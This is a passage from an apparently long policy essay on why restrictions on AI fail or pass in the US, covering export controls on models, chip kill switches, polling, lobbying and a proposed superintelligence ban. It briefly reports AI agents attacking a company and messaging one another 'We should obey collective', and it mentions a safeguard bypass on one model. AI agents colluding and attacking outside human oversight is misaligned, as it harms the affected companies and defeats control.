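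Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. In January 2014, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015, an appeals court held that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June, and the bulk collection ended that November. After that, phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to ask them about particular numbers. Even under this narrower system, the NSA obtained about 534 million records in 2017 while investigating 40 targets. It stopped using the system in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

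Congress did cut back the power, about fourteen years after the collection began. From 2006, a court, an expiry date and congressional committees were meant to restrain the programme, but they did not end it until after a leak made it public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government applied an old power to AI in a new way in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The models were Claude Fable 5, released earlier that month, and Mythos 5, a similar model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

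*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

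The department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. During the suspension, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the administration approved.

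Congress had passed no new law for this. The department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but covered all foreigners. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service not subject to export controls. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

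Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments did not have to approve the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

Officials therefore had a motive to stretch an existing power and few checks to stop them. The department soon withdrew the order, but it did so after private negotiations with the company it had restricted. The episode also weakens the case for avoiding chip controls to keep the government out of AI, because the government already has considerable power over AI companies. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for using that power, which could restrain officials as well as empower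 them.

However, chip controls with a remote switch could let officials stop a company from running its models while it fought the order in court. The letter did not give the government that power, and the suspension took effect because Anthropic obeyed.

### Who could halt the chips

Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn objects that the plan explains how each country could cripple the other's computing but gives no procedure for settling disputes before either does so. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

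A government could also make such threats for reasons unrelated to AI safety. 1a3orn argues that China could gain from a halt on both sides if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project was dangerous, so a false pretext would be hard to expose. Governments already use control over scarce supplies as leverage. In April 2025, China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. At home, a president who could cut off access to AI could put similar pressure on a newspaper or an opposition campaign that relied on it.

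A government might also adopt only the parts of a plan that give it more control, a worry raised in Astral Codex Ten about Plan A's ban on new open-weight models. One commenter on 1a3orn's post argues that every plan for spreading power has a close variant that leaves power with the people carrying it out, who would rationally choose that variant. If this were always true, most constitutions would not exist, and governments have sometimes accepted limits on themselves. But the problem is real for an agreement between the United States and China, because China has little reason to insist on privacy for Americans, and American voters would have to insist on it themselves.

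Supporters of Plan A reply that unrestricted development could concentrate power even more. One company's AI might improve so quickly that no rival could catch up, and even if that company didn't seize power, it could end up with much of the income that now goes to workers. Astral Codex Ten expects the company's home government to intervene eventually, perhaps by sharing control with the company or taking it over. Plan A would hold all companies under the same rising limit on capability, so that none could gain a runaway lead.

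This reply is persuasive only if such a lead is likely. 1a3orn puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. If several companies and countries stay that close, they will limit one another's power, and a switch held by two governments would concentrate power more than competition does. But if AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and leaving the industry alone could be more dangerous than the switch. A chip register without a switch is easier to defend in either case, because officials could see who owns the chips but could not turn them off.

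### Which safeguards have worked

Expiry dates force officials to decide again, but renewal can become routine. In 2025, the Treasury lowered the cash-reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border from $10,000 to $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 after public opposition and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Each such order lasts at most 180 days, but the Treasury keeps issuing new ones. The latest runs until March 2027, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* reports. By contrast, the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date is a stronger safeguard when the legislature must approve renewal than when the agency can renew its own power.

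Courts can help only if someone can challenge the government before them. The secret court that approved the telephone programme normally heard only from the government. One company sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the department lifted the order a week later, which could leave the judge with nothing to decide. A law on AI controls could require officials to publish every halt order with reasons and defend it before a judge within days.

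Shared international control involves a trade-off between preventing threats and punishing cheating. If both countries had to approve a halt, neither could use the switch as a threat, but a country caught cheating could veto its own punishment. If either could act alone, as in Plan A, cheating would be easier to punish, but threats would be easier to make. Other countries could hold a deciding vote, though 1a3orn doubts that Washington or Beijing would agree to that. None of these arrangements would protect people from their own government if the other country did not care how that government treated them.

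Published audits can expose waste and abuse, but auditors usually can't make an agency change. The Treasury accepted GAO's 2024 recommendation to reduce the number of unused cash reports, yet in September 2026 the general reporting threshold was still $10,000. In *Illicit Finance* (2026), GAO found that the Treasury had given six law-enforcement agencies access to company-ownership records while it was still developing some of its policies against misuse.

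Limits on what inspectors may record offer better protection, because a later government can't misuse information that nobody collected. Inspection equipment that reports only whether a data centre passed a check leaves no archive of conversations to search. A government that wanted the conversations would have to install different equipment or alter the existing equipment, and technicians would probably notice. But phone companies knew about the NSA's collection for years and were legally barred from revealing it, so the law would also have to let data-centre operators disclose such a change.

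## Why restrictions with public support fail to become law

Audits, courts and expiry dates can restrain AI controls only after a legislature adopts some. American legislators have adopted very few, although polls suggest that most voters want to slow AI down. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of the 1,001 voters in a July 2023 YouGov survey preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution commissioned the survey, but later polls by neutral organisations had broadly similar results. More than three years after the survey, Congress had passed no law that caps training runs or makes owners of American data centres register their chips.

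### What Americans tell pollsters

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, says 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. He does not name the poll, but several have found similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 and 2 per cent. YouGov's surveys for The Economist found 71 and 2 per cent in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 65 and 1 per cent a few weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In July, YouGov found 63 and 2 per cent.

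Two other pollsters found slightly more impatience. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. (The AP-NORC results do include a figure of 67 per cent, but it is the share who disapprove of Trump's performance on AI.)

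| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | Voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Adults | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov | July | Adults | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published October | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

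The results vary partly because the questions differ. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Questions about pace alone also don't ask people to give anything up, so polls that mention a trade-off are more informative. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

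Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In the same Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But only 36 per cent of the voters in Fox's January poll were confident that the federal government could regulate it properly. None of these questions described a particular restriction. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support customer checks, a ban on superintelligence or only higher electricity charges for data centres.

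### Whether the issue changes votes

A politician also wants to know whether an issue changes how people vote, which political scientists call its salience. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters whose views match the AP-NORC results. If 1 per cent of the 64,000 who think AI is moving too fast would switch candidates over it (640 votes), and 10 per cent of the 8,000 who think it is moving too slowly would do the same (800 votes), a legislator who sided with the majority would lose more votes than they gained.

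The evidence on how much AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 elections is mixed. In an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, but this does not show how much AI influenced their votes. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. Wiblin, who would like AI to matter more, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The article does not name the poll, and voters asked about one issue at a time can call many issues major.

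In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to help defeat Republican incumbents. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data-centre construction. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* that much of the opposition is about electricity bills and noise. A government can answer those complaints by making technology companies pay for their own power, which would do little to limit AI training runs.

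Salience also affects what a new majority does first. The Democrats plan to focus their first hundred days on the cost of living and investigating the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the election, but she does not lead a committee.

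### The votes needed in the new Congress

Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto, which is 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives when everyone votes.

The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 from January 2027, as CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reports. They therefore need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. In the House they had won at least 259 seats by 2 December, with three still undecided, according to Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. They will be 28 to 31 votes short of an override there. (Wiblin's early count of at least 250 seats had put the gap as high as 40.)

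A veto override needs a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans if every Democrat votes for it. If a tenth of Democrats in each chamber voted no, it would need almost two-fifths of Republican senators and a third of House Republicans. Those Republicans answer to voters who are less worried about AI than Democrats are. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

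Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. He doubts that strong rules could get the 67 needed to override a veto. After the election, Trump posted a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it. He told the New York Times that he was open to working with Democrats on good ideas but that "they have to come to us" (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026).

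Congress has overridden about 4 per cent of presidential vetoes since 1789, including one in Trump's first term. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it left in place a law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Members of both parties badly wanted that bill to pass, which is why Wiblin suggests attaching modest AI measures to defence and spending bills. A cap on training runs would be harder to attach, since opponents could threaten to hold up the whole bill until its sponsors removed the cap.

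### Who would pay for a restriction

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often defeats a large group with more to gain in total. Suppose an AI safety bill would cost five AI companies $10 billion each and be worth $400 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $104 billion, about twice what the companies would lose. But a company that could cut the bill's chances by one percentage point would save $100 million on average, enough to justify hiring many lobbyists. A voter whose letter raised the bill's chances by one in a million would gain 0.04 cents on average, and if the bill passed, she would get the full $400 whether or not she had written.

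James Q. Wilson developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. When the costs fall on a few and the benefits on many, he expected the policy to fail unless a skilled advocate could rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. He called this entrepreneurial politics, and a cap on training runs fits it well. When both the costs and the benefits are concentrated, organised groups fight on both sides. Disputes over data centres fit that pattern, because neighbours suffer the noise and have a strong reason to attend council meetings. The theory predicts roughly what happened in 2026, when many cities restricted data centres and Congress did not restrict AI.

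However, the costs of limiting AI are less concentrated than this suggests. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. That figure exaggerates the economy's dependence on AI because, as Furman noted, without the AI boom interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Even so, a sudden limit on AI training would hurt construction workers, pension funds and the states that tax them, as well as five companies.

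Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that this kind of dependence constrains governments even when companies don't lobby. If a law makes companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame whoever is in office. Politicians foresee this and avoid such laws. Their incentive to do so is stronger because voters would feel a recession before the next election but would never see a catastrophe that the law had prevented. This obstacle is much greater for a cap or a moratorium than for a chip register, which need not reduce investment. It would shrink if the boom ended by itself.

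### What the campaign money bought

The 2026 elections were an early test of Olson's theory as applied to AI, because both sides raised large sums. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules. Anthropic and Amodei back its opponent, Public First, which wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

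The side with diffuse benefits spent more, which Olson would not have expected. But its money came largely from a few rich donors and the AI company Anthropic, so the public had not overcome the collective action problem Olson described. Anthropic's support also makes Public First an uncertain ally for anyone who wants a stop, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes one.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, with two races undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, one of its candidates, later lost one of those two races (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026). These success rates mean little, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. They included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, on whom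 the network and a linked committee spent more than $4 million in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Graham and Hyde-Smith were both Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so AI may have had little to do with either defeat.

The most expensive contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Politicians elsewhere could reasonably have taken his loss as a warning. But the victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept's analysis of election records in late October found that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had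 gone to contested general-election races.

The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But a donor needs the support of far fewer legislators to block a federal law than to pass one. If all 56 Democratic senators support a bill, 41 of the 44 Republicans can still stop it with a filibuster, and 34 senators can sustain a veto. Campaign money may help hold those groups together, but it cannot explain the earlier failures, because Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025.

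### A governor, a senator and a president

California came close to adopting customer checks in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Data-centre operators would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train such a model. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

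Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. An override would have required 54 votes in the state assembly, where fewer than 50 members had voted for the bill, and the legislature has not overridden a veto since around 1980.

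Poll results on the bill depended heavily on how the pollster described it. Surveys commissioned by a group that favours regulation found large majorities for it, while one commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce found that more people opposed it than supported it. A governor could therefore cite a poll for signing or vetoing the bill. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but omits the earlier bill's customer checks. Wiener won a seat in Congress in 2026 with help from Public First.

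The industry also lost in Washington. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz wanted the Senate to keep a version of this provision, but seventeen Republican governors and many state attorneys general objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but withdrew her support a day later because she feared it would undermine state laws that protect children and musicians. Every Democrat opposed the provision, so four Republican senators were enough to defeat it. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

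That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost, and other supporters probably did the same. The vote left states free to restrict AI but did not itself restrict it. It shows that the difficulty of passing federal laws protects existing rules, including strict state ones. Trump could not cancel those state laws himself, so in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

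The US rule on worldwide chip exports did not go through Congress. President Biden's Commerce Department issued it as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. As the law firm Steptoe (2025) explains, the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, remained cut off. Every other country could import the equivalent of up to about 50,000 H100 chips by 2027 before stricter licensing applied. Orders of up to 1,700 chips did not count towards that total.

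The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with it. Poland and Israel resented being placed in the middle group, and chip-makers and cloud companies expected to lose sales. The benefits of keeping chips from smugglers would have been spread across everyone else, and hardly any of them had heard of the rule. This case closely fits Olson's theory. The reversal was quick because neither issuing nor withdrawing the rule required a vote in Congress, as was also true of Executive Order 14110.

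When Newsom, Blackburn and Trump's officials explained their decisions, none of them claimed that the measure at issue would require household surveillance. This is good evidence for Habryka's view that AI restrictions have not failed for lack of unintrusive options. It doesn't show that civil liberties are politically unimportant, because none of these measures involved home computers.

### The Clipper chip

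In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. Each chip held its own secret key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy. When someone made a call, the chip encrypted the conversation and also transmitted the key for that call, locked with the chip's secret key. Police with legal permission for a wiretap could combine the two halves and unlock the call.

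The administration stressed that the chip was voluntary and gave the police no new power to tap phones, but in a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, 80 per cent opposed the chip after pollsters described it. Technology companies feared that foreign customers would not buy American products built to let the American government listen. That June, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could keep their calls encrypted while preventing the police from opening them. They only had to try false versions of the locked key until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

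Clipper's critics were mostly right about the technology. The government would have held keys to private conversations, and documents released in 1995 showed that officials had discussed making such systems compulsory. Concentrated and diffuse interests both opposed the chip. Companies wanted to protect their sales and ordinary people wanted to keep their calls private, so the opposition combined a large majority with the kind of small, organised group that usually has the advantage.

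In 2025 members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location, to make smuggling harder. Nvidia invoked Clipper to oppose the idea, though it is much less intrusive. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its response to a signal from a server at a known position. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or give the server a key to its owner's data.

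That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published an essay against building backdoors, "kill switches" or spyware into chips, and cited Clipper as a warning. His argument is reasonable against a remote switch, which a hacker could learn to use, but mostly wrong about a location check of this kind. By December, Nvidia had built optional software that let customers track where their own chips were, so it apparently thought such checks were possible without a backdoor.

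A legislator who has a few minutes to consider a bill may not distinguish the proposed measure from a backdoor. The word "backdoor" is easy to understand, but rebutting the charge requires explaining signal delays and cryptographic keys. A company that stands to lose sales may therefore succeed with a civil-liberties objection that does not apply to the measure.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have begun to write the civil-liberties objection into law before anyone has tried to enforce a limit on home computers. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local authorities may restrict that ability only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply much the same test to laws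 that limit fundamental rights, and many laws fail it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative bills for state legislators, has published a model version of the act. Legislators in other states, including Ohio, have introduced similar bills.

The laws do not distinguish a laptop from a building full of AI chips. A state that passed such a law and later wanted to cap training runs would have to defend the cap in court, even if it affected only a few companies. The state could argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but a judge would want evidence that the danger was real and that no milder measure would work. A chip register would be easier to defend because it would not stop anyone from using a chip.

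Montana's right-to-compute law cannot block a federal restriction, because valid federal law overrides state law, but its political effect could be larger than its legal one. It gives residents who have never thought about chip controls a reason to see them as an attack on a right they already have, and members of Congress from states with such laws will hear those objections. A state legislature can repeal such a law by an ordinary majority, but in 2025 some New Hampshire legislators proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution, where adding or removing an amendment takes three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters.

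## What makes a restriction politically possible

Congress sometimes passes a law that a powerful industry has blocked for years. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990, after about fourteen years of failed bills, Congress made tanker owners pay much more for oil spills and required new tankers to have double hulls. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final version.

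Oil companies had as much reason to fight the law in 1990 as before, so Olson's theory alone cannot explain the timing. The political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland each have a theory of when a blocked proposal gets through, and these theories help explain what happened to AI restrictions in 2026.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon's team conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington, mostly about health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a proposal has a serious chance only when three conditions are met at the same time. People in government must see a problem they ought to fix, specialists must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood must favour action, perhaps because an election has changed who holds office. Kingdon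 called the short period when all three conditions are met a policy window. Advocates often keep a proposal for years until a suitable problem appears.

The theory is hard to test, because after a law has passed a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a change of mood that preceded it. It is more useful as a checklist, and by late 2026 AI restrictions met much of that checklist: AI agents had attacked a company, several groups had drafted bills, and an election had changed the majority in both chambers. But a policy window only gets a proposal considered, and overriding a veto still takes the same number of votes.

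In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied the shocks that often open such windows. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. He found that similar disasters had very different effects on policy. American seismologists and engineers used each large earthquake to press Congress for research and safer buildings. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress after hurricanes, so it mostly discussed relief.

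Birkland's cases and later ones suggest that a shock is most likely to produce a law under four conditions:

1. The harm is too visible for officials to play down.
2. People blame something that a law could change.
3. An organised group already has a proposal.
4. Opponents lack the votes to block it.

The school shooting at Sandy Hook in December 2012 met the first three conditions. A gunman killed twenty children and six staff. Advocates had long wanted background checks on more gun sales, and about nine in ten Americans supported the idea. The following April, 54 senators voted for such a measure, but it needed 60 votes.

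The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was weaker than either case on the first condition, because it did little damage and most people had never heard of the company. The public also had to rely on the companies to learn about it. Sen. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quoted messages that investigators had found among the agents, including "We should obey collective". These messages made a technical failure easy to imagine, so they may have had some of the effect that photographs of oil-covered seabirds had in 1989.

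### From a pause letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

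The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. This demand was more drastic than the previous one but less immediate. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Obama on national security. People with such different politics could agree partly because the statement set no limit on computing power and would not have required any company to withdraw a product.

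AI company staff published their own open letter in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Wiblin thinks the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon had warned that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wiblin's view is an impression rather than a count of votes, but the timing fits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

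They introduced the bill on 23 and 24 September. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

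People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says this could apply to company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a fiftieth of the computing power used for Grok 4, so the pause would stop every leading American developer. People could still train models at home, since sixteen H100s would need about 40 years to reach the threshold. But according to The Standard, the pause would also forbid modifying or fine-tuning covered systems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the rule applies to models that are already public, a small firm that adapted this one on rented chips could break the law.

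The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. This would keep the limit from weakening as algorithms improve, but it could also extend the law to much smaller machines. If officials lowered the threshold threefold each year, it would be about 4 × 10²² operations after five years, which sixteen H100s could reach in two months.

### What became sayable and what gained votes

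By December 2026 both versions of the bill were still in committee, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

Politicians had meanwhile become much freer to talk about stopping AI. Miotti quotes Vice President JD Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing out AI proposals and that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the ban. This fits the Mackinac Center's account of the Overton window fairly well, because polls had shown majorities for slowing AI since 2023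 and politicians were catching up with public opinion.

The ban's radicalism only partly explains its lack of votes, because milder bills had stalled too. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, and Congress had still not passed it more than a year later.

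Britain has a similar gap between what politicians call for and what becomes law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to make little progress after its second reading, due on 13 November, because bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

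### Whether a radical demand helps a moderate one

Proposing a ban, even one that never passes, might make a licence or a waiting period look reasonable. Yglesias doubts this, but experiments provide some evidence that radicals can help moderates, mostly through their tactics rather than their demands.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement and about a second group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Support did not increase when the second group had a radical agenda but used ordinary tactics.

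A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Other events that month could have contributed to the rise, and the study measured support for an organisation rather than for a law.

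Sanders and Casar are making a radical demand through ordinary legislative methods, so the experiments suggest that their bill will do little to help milder bills. The Alliance for Secure AI used the ban to present itself as moderate. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the group's chief executive praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". This doesn't show that the contrast won anyone over. Some milder proposals came before the bill, so they cannot be a result of it. In July, for example, members of both parties sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

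The experiments tested public opinion, and bargaining with an industry may work differently, because a company that fears a severe law has a reason to accept a mild one. California adopted SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, only after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so it is hard to say how much the threat of the stricter bill contributed.

A radical bill could also turn an issue that divides both parties internally into a partisan one. An override needs at least eleven Republican senators, and some may find it harder to support a cause whose best-known bill comes from Sanders and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders seems aware of this risk, since he attended a September conference on AI alongside Bannon and other Republicans.

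### ControlAI's briefings

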